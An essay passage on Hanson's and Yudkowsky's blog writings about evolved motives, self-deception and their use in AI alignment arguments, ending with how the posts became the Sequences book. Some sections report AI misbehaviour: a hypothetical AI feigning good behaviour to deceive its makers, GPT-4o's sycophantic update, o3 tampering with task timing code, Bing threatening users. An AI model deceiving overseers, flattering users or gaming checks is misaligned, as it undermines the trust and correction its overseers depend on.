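Another, simpler explanation is that sick people buy too much medicine, even when nobody is watching, because they are frightened, cannot judge which treatments work, and often pay little of the cost themselves. The doctor who objected to the RAND post described his patients similarly. The RAND experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that people will use extra care that does them little good. A better test would vary the audience. If Hanson is right, people should spend more on a relative's treatment when their friends can see it, and take little interest in a surgeon's death rate even if someone hands them the figure. People who are only frightened and badly informed should want the figure, and having an audience should make little difference to their spending.

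### Politics, shared opinions and bending the rules

In "Politics Isn't About Policy" (September 2008), Hanson listed similar claims about food, charity, school and a dozen or so other things. By "X is not about Y" he meant that the function people usually give for a behaviour drives it less than some other function does. His example for politics was the election of a class president at an American high school, where pupils care about the result although the president decides almost nothing. Hanson thought that they care because the winner's clique gains status, and that adults vote partly for the same reason.

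Two months later, Hanson responded to an essay on religion by the anthropologist Pascal Boyer. In the post, which Econlib (2008) quotes, he called the pleasure of sharing an unusual belief with friends "EVIL" and told readers to learn to be horrified by it, because it rewards people for agreeing with their friends whether or not the belief is true. The Econlib blogger reasonably asked whether Hanson should then stop holding meet-ups for Overcoming Bias, whose readers were proud of thinking differently from most people.

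Signalling can explain almost anything if nobody says in advance what it rules out. A blogger at Econlib (2009) complained that if even a peacock's useless tail counts as a signal, it is hard to see what would count against the theory. Biologists can test the peacock case by trimming a male's tail and counting his mates, so the complaint is too strong there. It is more serious for the high-school election, because Hanson offered no comparable test.

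He later proposed that evading rules was the main reason humans have such large brains. Anthropologists report that nomadic foragers share food and punish anyone who tries to dominate. In *Homo Hypocritus* (2010), Hanson wondered why such people would need brains that use so much energy for political scheming. He answered that rules stated in words have unclear limits, so a clever forager could stay just within them or persuade others that he had. Foragers also punish deliberate evasion, so it would help a forager to be unaware of his own. With Kevin Simler, he extended the argument to art, education, religion and other institutions in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), which argues that people pursue selfish ends while hiding them from their own conscious minds.

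### Yudkowsky's warnings about politics and power

Yudkowsky wrote about evolved bias mainly to warn readers about their own biases. In *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007) he wrote that people treat arguments as soldiers. They support every argument for their own side because criticizing one feels like helping the enemy. He complained about a standard puzzle in AI research in which Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon is both. The puzzle is about how to reason when general rules conflict, but the implied insult is likely to distract a Republican student. Yudkowsky advised writers to choose another example or, if they had to discuss politics, to use Louis XVI. His advice is good even if political anger does not come, as he thought, from a time when taking the wrong side could get a person killed.

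"Why Does Power Corrupt?" (October 2008) is closer to Trivers. Yudkowsky imagined a young man who sincerely believes that the tribe's rulers are corrupt and that he would do better. His sincerity wins him followers. Once in power, he enjoys it, and it seems only right to him that he should have several wives and his children should get more meat. He never planned this, even subconsciously. Men who behaved this way left more descendants, who tend to behave the same way.

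Yudkowsky said he had felt something similar. After a reporter wrote an unfair article about him, he wrote his own account and realized that he could make the reporter look bad by telling only his own side. He felt a surge of pleasure that took several minutes to fade. He concluded that people corrupted by power are not "evil mutants", and that readers should expect the same weakness in themselves. In his view, anyone who resists the temptation should look for ways to avoid taking power, as George Washington did, rather than decide that they can safely rule.

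Yudkowsky mentioned a serious difficulty with the story: hunter-gatherer bands tend to prevent any man from becoming a chief. If few ancestors held such power, selection could do little to shape how people use it. Hanson later started "Homo Hypocritus" with the same fact. One commenter pointed out that any intelligent system would want the power to achieve its goals, and that only a taste for power over other people needs a special evolutionary explanation.

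In his next post, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argued more generally that people may believe they are acting for the good of others while separate adaptations turn the result to their own advantage. He therefore thought people should distrust their own reasoning when they conclude that they should seize power for the greater good. He added that this tendency would not appear by itself in an AI's code, as he had said in 2001 about retaliation. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had assumed, not shown, that this is why power corrupts.

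"Ethical Inhibitions", published a few days later, asked why people feel they must not steal even when nobody is looking. Fear of punishment should be enough, and the extra feeling seems to make them miss safe opportunities. Yudkowsky tentatively suggested that people underestimate the chance of getting caught. Suppose some silver spoons are worth 1 to a thief, and he loses 50 if he is caught. If he puts the risk at 1 per cent, he expects to gain 0.5, but if the true risk is 3 per cent, he loses 0.5 on average. An ancestor who felt that he must not steal would have done better than one who relied on the wrong estimate.

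Hanson asked why evolution had not just raised people's estimate of the risk, which seemed simpler to him. Yudkowsky answered that selection produces feelings more easily than knowledge, as with the fear of snakes. Another commenter added that a sense of shame can adapt to local rules, whereas someone with only a general fear of getting caught would not know which acts the tribe forbids. Others thought parents and culture instil the feeling, and one reader could not remember ever having had it.

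Yudkowsky told readers to heed this unease if they were ever tempted to rob a bank for a good cause. Less than a week earlier, he had told them to resist another evolved feeling, the pleasure of power. Both pieces of advice may be right, but readers cannot tell from evolution alone which feelings to trust. He thought the unease evolved because thieves got hurt, which is little evidence of whether a theft would help the people it was meant to help. He also made a stronger argument from history, that few people who lied or killed for the greater good seem to have achieved it. Commenters disputed this too, citing the American Revolution and the emperor Augustus as counterexamples.

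### Whether an evolved cause makes a motive selfish

By February 2009 Yudkowsky thought that he and Hanson meant different things when they explained behaviour by evolution. In *Cynicism in Ev-Psych (and Econ?)*, Yudkowsky (2009) took the example of a man who says he loves his wife for her mind. An evolutionary psychologist would say that the man's love is real but that the emotion exists because it helped his ancestors reproduce, and might check whether he still admired her mind once her looks had faded. Yudkowsky thought Hanson tended to assume, more cynically, that the man had only ever wanted her body and had told himself a flattering story.

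He also argued that the less cynical explanation is simpler in evolutionary terms. If ancestors preferred partners who would stay with them, selection could have produced people who become genuinely committed. A mechanism for faking commitment without knowing it is more complicated, so anyone who proposes one needs evidence. This is a reasonable starting point, though Trivers's argument explains why selection might sometimes favour the more complicated mechanism.

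Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood him. He said he was usually talking about distal causes, the reasons a behaviour evolved, whereas Yudkowsky was talking about proximate causes, what happens in the person's mind. Yudkowsky reminded him of an earlier exchange about the logician Raymond Smullyan, who wrote puzzles in informal language. Yudkowsky had said Smullyan wanted readers to understand him. Hanson had answered that humans evolved to do what signals high status and to believe, when possible, that they do it for nobler purposes. Hanson now said this did not contradict Yudkowsky, since the wish to be understood might well be Smullyan's conscious intention.

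In a follow-up, "The Evolutionary-Cognitive Boundary", Yudkowsky explained why the difference matters for prediction. Suppose managers are rude to subordinates "to signal status". They may have inherited a tendency to be rude that once raised their ancestors' status, in which case they might be just as rude in anonymous messages, where it gains them nothing. Or their brains may be working out, consciously or not, how to impress people. Since a brain, unlike past selection, can adjust to current circumstances, their rudeness should then vary with local customs and be worst in front of those they most want to impress.

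Hanson agreed that the distinction was sensible and that separate words would be useful. But he thought most actions combine inherited strategies, conscious planning and unconscious planning, and that people often need to discuss behaviour without knowing how much each contributes. Anna Salamon, a commenter, gave the fear of heights as an example. People acquire it easily because of their evolutionary past, but it also responds to bad falls and, partly, to knowing that a particular cliff is safe. Yudkowsky answered that such mixtures do not blur the difference between the two processes. He preferred to keep both hypotheses in mind, even without evidence to decide between them.

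Yudkowsky had the better argument about selfishness. The reason a feeling evolved need not be an aim of the person who feels it, as he had argued about anger in 2007. To show a selfish motive, an observer would need evidence that the behaviour changes when the personal benefit changes. If a woman pays less for her brother's treatment once she knows nobody will find out, she probably wanted to impress someone. If she pays the same, her concern may be sincere, even if it evolved as a signal. Hanson's own theory of medicine assumes that people honestly care about their allies.

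Hanson's wording still invited the more cynical reading. In *The Cynic's Conundrum*, an essay on his university website, he notes that a cynic can accept that high motives fill people's conscious thoughts and still say that low motives better explain what they do. *Ad hoc explanations*, a critic's reply to him, quotes him as saying that *The Elephant in the Brain* uses "motives" to mean the purposes a behaviour achieves, and that he and Simler did not try to settle how aware people are of them. In ordinary English, though, a motive is in a person's mind. Econlib (2017) quotes his complaint that almost nobody minds being told they eat for nutrition, yet many object when he explains their behaviour as signalling. Nobody feels accused by an explanation of hunger, but someone who hears that she visits a sick friend to look loyal will reasonably take it as a claim about her intentions.

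### Experiments on self-deception

Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel set out the theory of self-deception at length in 2011. *Protesting too much*, a published response by McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2011), argued that people who deceive themselves may also be signalling to themselves, as when someone keeps repeating a flattering claim he does not quite believe. On that view, self-deception need not be aimed at other people.

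Economists have since tested whether people fool themselves more when they have someone to persuade. In "Deception and Self-Deception" (2019), Schwardmann and van der Weele gave people a difficult test and told half of them they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before these conversations, the researchers privately asked everyone how well they thought they had done. Those who expected to persuade someone overrated themselves more. The researchers also used unreliable feedback to raise or lower people's confidence, and found that more confident people were more persuasive.

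Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) found a similar effect at international debating competitions, where teams are randomly assigned a side to argue. Even before the debate started, debaters had begun to believe that the facts favoured their side and had become more sympathetic to its cause.

These experiments support Trivers's main prediction, that having someone to persuade makes people believe what they want others to believe. People changed their beliefs soon after learning of a new incentive, so their brains were responding to the present situation and not just repeating a fixed habit. In the 2009 exchange, Hanson included this kind of unconscious planning among his three sources of behaviour, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was a proper target for cynicism.

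The experiments are weaker evidence that self-deception is an adaptation. Someone preparing to argue a case thinks mostly of points in its favour, and this could convince him without any mechanism that evolved for deceiving others. Researchers could test for a more specialized ability, for example by seeing whether people deceive themselves less when listeners can easily check the facts.

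## The 2008 posts that applied evolution to artificial minds

In December 2007 Yudkowsky thought it was too early to discuss Friendly AI on the blog. He returned to the subject in June 2008 with "Optimization and the Singularity", and over the next seven months he used his material on evolution to build an argument about machines. He started with optimization, a concept that covers natural selection, people and computers.

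### Optimization processes

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, the book version of the June post, Yudkowsky described a mind's power as its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. The possibilities may be designs, such as the ways to reassemble the parts of a car. Very few of these arrangements make a vehicle, and fewer still make one as good as the original, so a car reassembled at random would almost certainly not move. The possibilities may also be futures, as when someone plans a journey. Anything that hits such targets is an optimization process. Natural selection qualifies because it produces eyes and wings, which atoms thrown together at random would practically never form.

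He later proposed measuring this power in bits. If only one possible outcome in 1,024 is as good as the one a process achieved, the process has exerted ten bits of optimization, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. "Good" means good by the process's own standard, so a process that reliably produces terrible outcomes can score as highly as one that produces what people want.

*My Naturalistic Awakening* explains how he reached this view. For years he had compared only human intelligence and natural selection, and had treated them as opposites. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forces a particular outcome without thinking or evolving, much like the Outcome Pump in his post about the burning building. This third case led him to look for what all three had in common, and he concluded that each squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

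This changed how Yudkowsky thought about goals. Nobody expects an Outcome Pump to reconsider, but people who hear that an AI has a goal tend to imagine someone who wants something and might reconsider, or realize that the programmers meant something else. He now pictured an AI as a model linking actions to outcomes and a utility function ranking those outcomes, and he saw that the function could be anything. In 2001 he had recommended Friendly AI as a precaution, but he now concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would certainly have wiped out humanity by turning everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

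A commenter called Roko objected that his own mind did not work this way and that an AI's need not either. He gave the example of a tiny program that switches the world between state A and state B forever. If it preferred A to B, it would stop at A. Another commenter replied that the program does maximize a utility function, one that gives 1 to a history in which the states alternate and 0 to every other history. Roko answered that on this definition every agent is trivially a utility maximizer. He was right, because anyone can invent a function that gives the top score to whatever an agent does. Since this description fits any possible behaviour, it cannot predict what an agent will do. Tim Tyler's idea that organisms maximize the fitness they "expect" had the same problem.

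Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximize expected utility, and his June post had already called the term "optimization process" an approximation when applied to people or to evolution. But he still treated AI as a utility maximizer. Roko had also said he had seen no evidence that self-rewriting minds tend to become utility maximizers, and Yudkowsky's reply gave none. Yudkowsky made a good case that such a machine would be dangerous, but a much weaker case that AI developers would end up creating it.

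### The steps of the argument

Yudkowsky spread the rest of the argument over many posts and did not number its steps. They run roughly as follows:

1. Complex adaptations need many genes that nearly everyone in a species has, so all humans share one basic mental design.
2. This design is a tiny part of the range of possible minds.
3. People predict other minds by imagining themselves in their place, so they expect machines to have human traits.
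4. Human kindness depends on evolved machinery, so an AI will not become kind merely because someone brings it up kindly.
5. Examples of what people want do not determine which concept an AI will learn from them.
6. Human values have many parts, and a powerful AI that lacks even one of them could make the future worthless.

### One design for everyone

The day after the post on optimization, Yudkowsky published *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, which repeated his 2002 argument that complicated machinery can evolve only from parts that are already common. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) had made the academic version of the argument in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, to explain how people can all differ genetically and still share the same complex psychological adaptations.

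Yudkowsky concluded that Einstein must have had very nearly the same brain design as a village idiot. He made one exception for differences between the sexes, because neither sex can ever replace the other. As evidence, he noted that anthropologists hardly bother to report that a newly discovered tribe tells stories or gets jealous. He also wrote that people in every known culture show joy, fear and anger with the same facial expressions. That example has not held up so well, because in 2016 Carlos Crivelli and colleagues found that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea tended to see a threat in the gasping face that Westerners read as fear.

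One commenter noticed that a gene can start to spread well before the gene it depends on is universal. Suppose gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage only to people who also have gene A. If a fifth of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 1 per cent, which is easily enough for selection to act on. But the advantage shrinks quickly as B depends on more genes. If B needs five other genes, each present in a tenth of the population, its average advantage is 0.05 × 0.1⁵, or one in two million. So the argument works for machinery with many parts but allows differences that depend on one or two genes.

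Another commenter, razib, thought some personality types might survive because they do well only while they are rare. He also mentioned that about 2 per cent of people may be unable to recognize faces, which others had missed because those affected find ways to cope. Differences like these matter a great deal to psychologists but hardly affect the argument about AI, which requires only that people share many traits that a machine might lack.

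### The range of possible minds

When people asked Yudkowsky what AIs would be like, he called it a trick question. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, his third post in three days, he compared the term "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. He drew a map on which all human minds fit into one small dot. Around the dot he put minds smarter than humans but still recognizably people, then whatever such people might grow into, and then everything else that could count as a mind. He placed natural selection outside all of these, in the larger space of optimization processes.

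Yudkowsky advised readers to distrust any claim about all possible minds, such as "any sufficiently intelligent mind will be kind." A trillion bits can describe up to 2 to the power of a trillion different minds, and a single exception would make such a claim false.

A later commenter replied that some general statements hold however many minds there are. For example, mathematicians have proved that no computation can work out, for every possible computer program, whether the program will eventually stop, so none of these minds can do it either. This is a fair correction. Someone who says that all intelligent minds will be kind needs a reason as strong as that proof, but the number of possible minds does not rule out such a reason. Another reader suggested that intelligent minds would tend towards curiosity, cooperation and even altruism. Curiosity is plausible, since knowledge helps with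 almost any goal. Cooperation is useful mainly among those who can help or hurt one another, so a machine far more powerful than people might have little use for it.

The larger gap is between what is possible and what is likely. Nearly all strings of a million letters are gibberish, but nearly all books make sense because writers do not pick letters at random. AI developers do not pick minds at random either. The map shows that an unkind AI could exist, but whether anyone will build one depends on how developers go about it, which Yudkowsky wrote more about later in the summer.

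### Imagining a human and raising a child

In "Humans in Funny Suits" (July 2008), Yudkowsky complained that aliens in film and television are usually people in costume, with human minds as well as human bodies. He had already mocked screenwriters for AIs that stay cool and logical until enough stress makes them angry, and then make the standard human angry face. He explained that people do not notice what never varies. They assume that any intelligent being they meet can feel joy, just as they assume that any room they enter has oxygen.

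An experiment he had cited in 2006, on how people retell stories about God and an all-seeing computer, supports the idea that people do this. But the way someone arrived at a belief does not make it false. One supporter of raising an AI like a child later protested that he was not picturing a human baby. He expected the AI system OpenCog to learn kindness because of what he knew about its design, so anyone who disagreed would have to discuss that design.

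*Detached Lever Fallacy* is Yudkowsky's attempt to do that in general terms. The title comes from a television plot in which a captain boards an alien ship that can pass through solid objects. He pries off the lever that controls this ability and fits it to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality the lever would be useless without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers who typed "apple is-a fruit" into a database had made the same mistake. The word "apple" has a rich effect on people because their brains contain a lot of machinery for seeing, holding and eating apples.

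He thought a kind upbringing was another lever, one that works only on a mind built to respond to it. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also detect the cold and respond to it. Someone watching the coat grow may still credit only the weather. Children return kindness because selection gave them a tendency to do so, and a lizard given a human education would learn little from it. Children also do more than copy their surroundings. Those who grow up hearing a jumble of half-languages turn it into a new language with proper grammar. When Hanson asked whether a grown AI would at least depend on the environment that raised it, Yudkowsky answered that this would depend on how the programmers had made the young AI depend on its environment.

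That answer seems right, but he went further. He asked whether programmers were really going to write the code that makes a slighted AI resent them, and said that the response "would have to be explicitly programmed". A reader objected that programs often do things nobody wrote into them. The behavior of language models has since supported this objection. Their developers use a general learning method to train them to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which includes many examples of people sulking. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users, although no programmer had written code to make it do so.

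The example doesn't show that a machine with nice parents will turn out nice. A model trained to predict text learns to imitate cruel characters as well as kind ones, and which it imitates depends on further training that its developers have to design. People still find the comparison with children attractive. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* reviews De Kai's book *Raising AI*, which the reviewer picked up after coming to think of AI as more like a child to raise than an enemy to contain.

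### Smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make superintelligent machines love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what they had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky had asked in his 2006 chapter whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly in his *Reply to AIRisk*, accusing Yudkowsky of caring more about drama than truth and of confusing reinforcement learning in general with one kind of neural network. He added that a superintelligent machine would recognize expressions better than people do, and that a molecular picture would certainly not fool it.

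In *Magical Categories* (August 2008), Yudkowsky replied that the machine has to decide whether a molecular smiley counts as a smile, and that telling it from a face, which is easy, does not answer that question. Suppose the machine is trained on three smiling faces, labelled positive, and several frowns, two cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. The rules "a smiling human face" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all the labels. They give different results only for objects outside the training set, such as molecular smileys, so the labels cannot determine which rule is correct.

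An image of four black or white pixels can take 2⁴, or 16, forms, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules for sorting the images into smiles and non-smiles. After ten of the images have been labelled, 2⁶, or 64, rules still fit, and they split evenly on each of the six remaining images. Yudkowsky used an image 256 pixels on a side, which can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ forms, and the number of possible rules is 2 raised to that number. A learner can therefore generalize only if something in its design makes it favour some rules over others, which researchers call its inductive bias.

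Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story about the US Army. A neural network had learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks. It also did well on a second set of photographs, but it failed in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. He warned that the story might not be true. A reader who tried to trace it found many versions with differing details, but no original source.

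One commenter objected that this argument seemed to imply that neural networks could never work, when they often do. He suggested that a learner should prefer the simplest rule that fits. That helps with many problems, but another reader asked whether "tank" is simpler than "cloudy", and the answer is not obvious. An army and a solar power company would also want the learner to find different rules in the same photographs.

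Yudkowsky thought the difficulty was worst for words like "good" and "happy", because people settle new cases by consulting their other values. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to remove her feeding tube. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine what to do about her, because no ancient Greek had to think about life support. Much later, a commenter proposed that the machine should recognize unusual cases and ask a person. This is sensible, but the commenter saw that it fails when the machine cannot detect what makes a case unusual.

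Hibbard's plan had a second problem, which would remain even if the machine learned exactly what a smile is. While the machine was weak, the easiest way to get the smiles it wanted would be to please its programmers, so it would seem to work well. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Another commenter added that a machine that understood its situation would behave well early on mainly to deceive its makers, since the smiles it got from them would be trivial compared with the number it could manufacture later.

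### The exchange with Shane Legg

Shane Legg, who had written a thesis on superintelligent machines and would co-found DeepMind in 2010, agreed in the comments that happy faces made a bad goal, but he did not think a superintelligence would pursue them by mistake. In his view, intelligence is largely the ability to form reliable abstractions, or general concepts that help to predict the world. The network in the tank story had seen only a few photographs, all with the same flaw, whereas a superintelligence would have seen vast amounts of information from many sources and would form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness. He suspected that engineers could then "open up its 'brain'", find these models and make them the machine's goals without too much difficulty.

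Yudkowsky answered that there is no single correct abstraction for a thing. An apple, for example, can be classed as a red object, a product of evolution or something to sell. He accepted that some concepts help with prediction whatever a person's goals are, but argued that others are worth forming only for someone with particular values. When he saw a motorcyclist weaving through traffic, he thought that the man ought to be wearing a helmet. He had that thought because he cared whether the man lived, not because it helped him predict anything about the motorcyclist.

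Legg replied that people talk about right and wrong all day, citing soap operas, political debates and a friend who had phoned him about a break-up. He argued that a machine that did not understand human morals could not predict what people would do, so it would have good reason to learn those morals whether it meant to help people or to get rid of them. He added that understanding human morals would not make the machine adopt them.

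By this stage the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Legg was quite narrow. Yudkowsky expected even an unfriendly AI to model people's moral reasoning very accurately, but only to predict and manipulate them. For that purpose, bribes, flattery and drugs count the same as good deeds, since all of them can get people to say yes. The AI would not need to work out what people would approve of if they knew all the facts and had a thousand years to think. He compared this to a locked safe that Bob believes contains a diamond. To predict Bob, one needs to know what he believes about the diamond, but not whether it is there. Yet Yudkowsky also wrote that the step from an accurate model of human morality to the idealized version might be fairly short and that programmers might manage it, most of which Legg could have accepted.

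### What language models have learned

Legg's prediction about learning has held up well. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Changde Du and colleagues (2025) repeatedly showed AI models three objects and asked which was the odd one out. They collected 4.7 million answers covering 1,854 objects, and 66 dimensions could account for the choices. People could make sense of many of these dimensions, and the models grouped objects much as humans do. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) also found that language models form broadly human categories. The models did less well on finer distinctions, such as how much more typical a robin is of birds than a penguin is.

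Both groups studied ordinary objects, and the evidence on moral concepts is less formal. Some sixteen years after "Magical Categories", a reader asked a chatbot about the molecular smileys, and it distinguished them from happy people. He concluded that Yudkowsky's "magical" words had worked after all, and that counting the rules that fit the data had been a poor guide to how learning systems generalize. Another reader objected that developers had trained the chatbot to give answers that people rate highly, so it would say this whatever its goals were. The objection is right that the answer doesn't reveal the chatbot's goals. But the chatbot has to identify the answer people want in order to give it, and a naive reading of the 2008 post would cast doubt on whether it could.

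As the exchange with Legg shows, the post did not depend on a superintelligence failing to understand people. Its main error was that it underestimated how much a machine could learn from human examples. Yudkowsky wrote that solving the problem would mean giving up both learning from labelled data and human-written definitions. Language models get most of their concepts from predicting unlabelled text, and developers then use a much smaller number of human ratings to shape how the models behave.

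That second stage closely resembles Hibbard's plan, and it has some of the faults Yudkowsky expected. One model learns to predict which answers people will like, and its predictions are used to reward another model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with almost anything they told it. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The update had moved the model towards answers that win immediate approval, at the expense of those people would endorse on reflection.

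Other models have acted against wishes they could evidently identify. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by interfering with the code that timed its work. When the researchers asked o3 whether the user had intended this, it answered no. Legg was right that machines would learn such concepts, but making the concepts govern what a machine does has been harder than he suspected.

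### Why a small omission might matter

Yudkowsky stated his conclusion in "Value is Fragile" on 29 January 2009, shortly before he left the blog. He argued that a future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. His best-known example is a mind that has nearly all human values but doesn't get bored of doing the same thing over and over. It might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time.

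For example, suppose people enjoy three activities, which are worth 10, 9 and 8 points for the first hour, and each becomes less enjoyable with repetition. A machine planning 300 hours for them has the correct scores but no information about the effect of repetition. It will assign all 300 hours to the first activity, because any other plan has a lower total by its calculation, and the people will have a terrible life even though the machine had most of the facts right.

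This argument doesn't depend on biology, although it is more plausible for creatures with many separate desires, as in Yudkowsky's account of godshatter. It applies only to a machine that makes its score as high as it can. A machine that copied how people already spend their time would include some variety, even if it had no information about why variety matters. Yudkowsky also granted that not every omission would be fatal. If the machine had left out the third activity, people would lose some pleasure but otherwise live normally.

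Whether anyone can still change the plan matters just as much. People who spent a whole day on the first activity would complain, and a machine that accepted corrections would learn by the next day that people get bored, so the conclusion is frightening only if nobody can correct the machine. Yudkowsky expected such a machine because he thought an AI that improved its own design could escape human control very quickly. Hanson disagreed and expected AI to improve more gradually.

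## How the evolution posts became standard reading

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early March 2009 and used his Overcoming Bias posts as its first content, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing as much good as possible with limited resources. He was also planning a book based on the posts. On 27 February, in *The Most Important Thing You Learned*, Yudkowsky (2009) asked readers which idea from the posts had mattered most to them so that he could decide what to include in the book.

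Most of the replies to *The Most Important Thing You Learned* named posts about evidence and belief, and only a handful mentioned evolution. One reader had stopped thinking of the human mind as a blank slate, and gave "study evolutionary psychology!" as the second most important lesson. Another ranked the point about adaptation-executers third. Someone else had learned from "Thou Art Godshatter" not to invent simple utility functions for people, as Yudkowsky had intended. The thread is only a rough guide to what the whole audience valued, because it drew keen readers who chose to reply, but nothing in it suggests that evolution was their favourite subject.

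### From a blog archive to a book

About half of Yudkowsky's posts ended up in thematic groups called sequences. The evolution group, "The Simple Math of Evolution", had nine posts. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, keeps the old list of sequences and does not include the evolution group among the four it labels "core". "Thou Art Godshatter" and "Evolutionary Psychology" did not belong to any sequence.

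The site's wiki also summarized the argument of each post in a paragraph. In 2011 LessWrong members began rereading the old posts in order, about one a day, with a new discussion for each. They reached "An Alien God" on 14 October and "Thou Art Godshatter" on 26 October. The new discussions sometimes went off topic. Under *[SEQ RERUN] Beware of Stephen J. Gould*, for example, someone argued about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Under *[SEQ RERUN] Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a reader who had gathered that Yudkowsky had found his own error asked why he couldn't redo the calculation.

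By September 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the renamed Singularity Institute, was turning the posts into an electronic book. In *Help us Optimize the Contents of the Sequences eBook* (2013) it asked readers what to add or remove. The only change planned for the evolution group at that stage was to add "Evolutionary Psychology", because it fitted well at the end and other posts often referred to it. The plan still included the speed-limit post.

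The book came out in 2015 as Yudkowsky's *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, and by then the evolution group had changed a good deal more:

| Place | Older sequence | 2015 book |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An Alien God | An Alien God |
| 2 | The Wonder of Evolution | The Wonder of Evolution |
| 3 | Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway) | Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway) |
| 4 | Speed limit and complexity bound | No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices |
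| 5 | Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers | Evolving to Extinction |
| 6 | No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices | The Tragedy of Group Selectionism |
| 7 | Evolving to Extinction | Fake Optimization Criteria |
| 8 | The Tragedy of Group Selectionism | Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers |
| 9 | Fake Optimization Criteria | Evolutionary Psychology |
| 10 | | An Especially Elegant Evpsych Experiment |
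| 11 | | Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization |
| 12 | | Thou Art Godshatter |

The editors didn't explain leaving out the speed-limit post, but Yudkowsky had already conceded on the wiki that its mathematics failed, which was probably reason enough to drop it. They also moved "Adaptation-Executers", which put all the chapters on how selection works before those on the human mind. The last five chapters are about people, ending with "Thou Art Godshatter".

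The rest of the November 2007 series is either scattered through the book or left out. "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" is in the next group, on goals in general. "Fake Utility Functions", the post all the biology was meant to prepare for, comes two parts later, after a long stretch on physics. The book omits "Why Does Power Corrupt?" and "Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism", although "Thou Art Godshatter" relies on the latter's explanation of rewards. It also omits Hanson's posts on self-deception and hidden motives, because it contains only Yudkowsky's writing.

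The evolution posts open the third part of the book, "The Machine in the Ghost". The description of that part on Read the Sequences' *The Machine in the Ghost* page begins with the question of why humans have not evolved to be more rational. Rob Bensinger's introduction to the part, *Minds* (2015), tells readers that they are minds "carved from weaker minds", trying to improve themselves by their own standards rather than evolution's. He writes that the evolution chapters should show them how far their ancestry, present biology and aspirations have diverged. He thought that people who cannot easily understand themselves by looking inward might learn more from processes that are obviously not human, such as natural selection and AI.

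Bensinger also wrote about AI at some length, including Friendly AI and the intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid rise in ability as an AI improves its own design. But he presented the volume as a book about human rationality, with AI used mainly for simple illustrations of how people think. Yudkowsky had written the evolution posts to prepare readers for an argument about AI, but in the book their main purpose was self-knowledge.

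### Who links to the posts

For each post, LessWrong lists the later posts and comments that link to it, and readers can see the most upvoted first. For *An Alien God*, twelve of the top twenty are Yudkowsky's own Overcoming Bias posts, and only two date from 2020 or later. For *Thou Art Godshatter*, only four are Yudkowsky's Overcoming Bias posts, while twelve date from 2020 or later, all of them about AI. So the first post was mostly a foundation for the rest of Yudkowsky's series, while other people still use the second in arguments about AI.

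The best-known later essay on the list for "An Alien God" is "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had been one of LessWrong's most popular writers. He used Moloch, a devouring god from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", to stand for competition that makes everyone give up things they value, even when nobody wants the result. Yudkowsky had used Azathoth in a similar way, to portray a mindless process as a monstrous god. Alexander knew the earlier post, because he linked to it, but he took his god from Ginsberg, and the link doesn't show how much Yudkowsky influenced him.

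Reading groups also kept returning to these posts. An online group reached the book's evolution chapters in October 2015, when activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its peak, according to the EA Forum. The site relaunched in late 2017 and recovered. In July 2025 a group that meets at Lighthaven, the LessWrong team's venue in Berkeley, linked to "An Alien God" when it announced its 44th session.

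These numbers are an imperfect measure of influence, because someone can link to a post without having read it recently, or in order to disagree with it. One of the links to "Thou Art Godshatter" comes from a 2022 post whose title says that some humans *are* fitness-maximizers. The lists also count some things twice. "Misgeneralization as a misnomer" appears once for LessWrong and again for the EA Forum, and two of the twelve recent AI pages are about the same podcast interview. Ranking by votes favours recent pages if the site now has more voters. Links also don't show how many people read a post without mentioning it, or whether it changed anyone's mind.

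For its ebook plan, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute counted links from posts inside the sequences to posts outside them. "Thou Art Godshatter" received 14 links, the third most, behind a post on thermodynamics and belief with 22 and one on how extra details make a prediction less likely with 16. "Fake Morality" received three. Godshatter thus seems to have been one of several ideas Yudkowsky relied on heavily in his own writing, with no special lead for evolution over probability.

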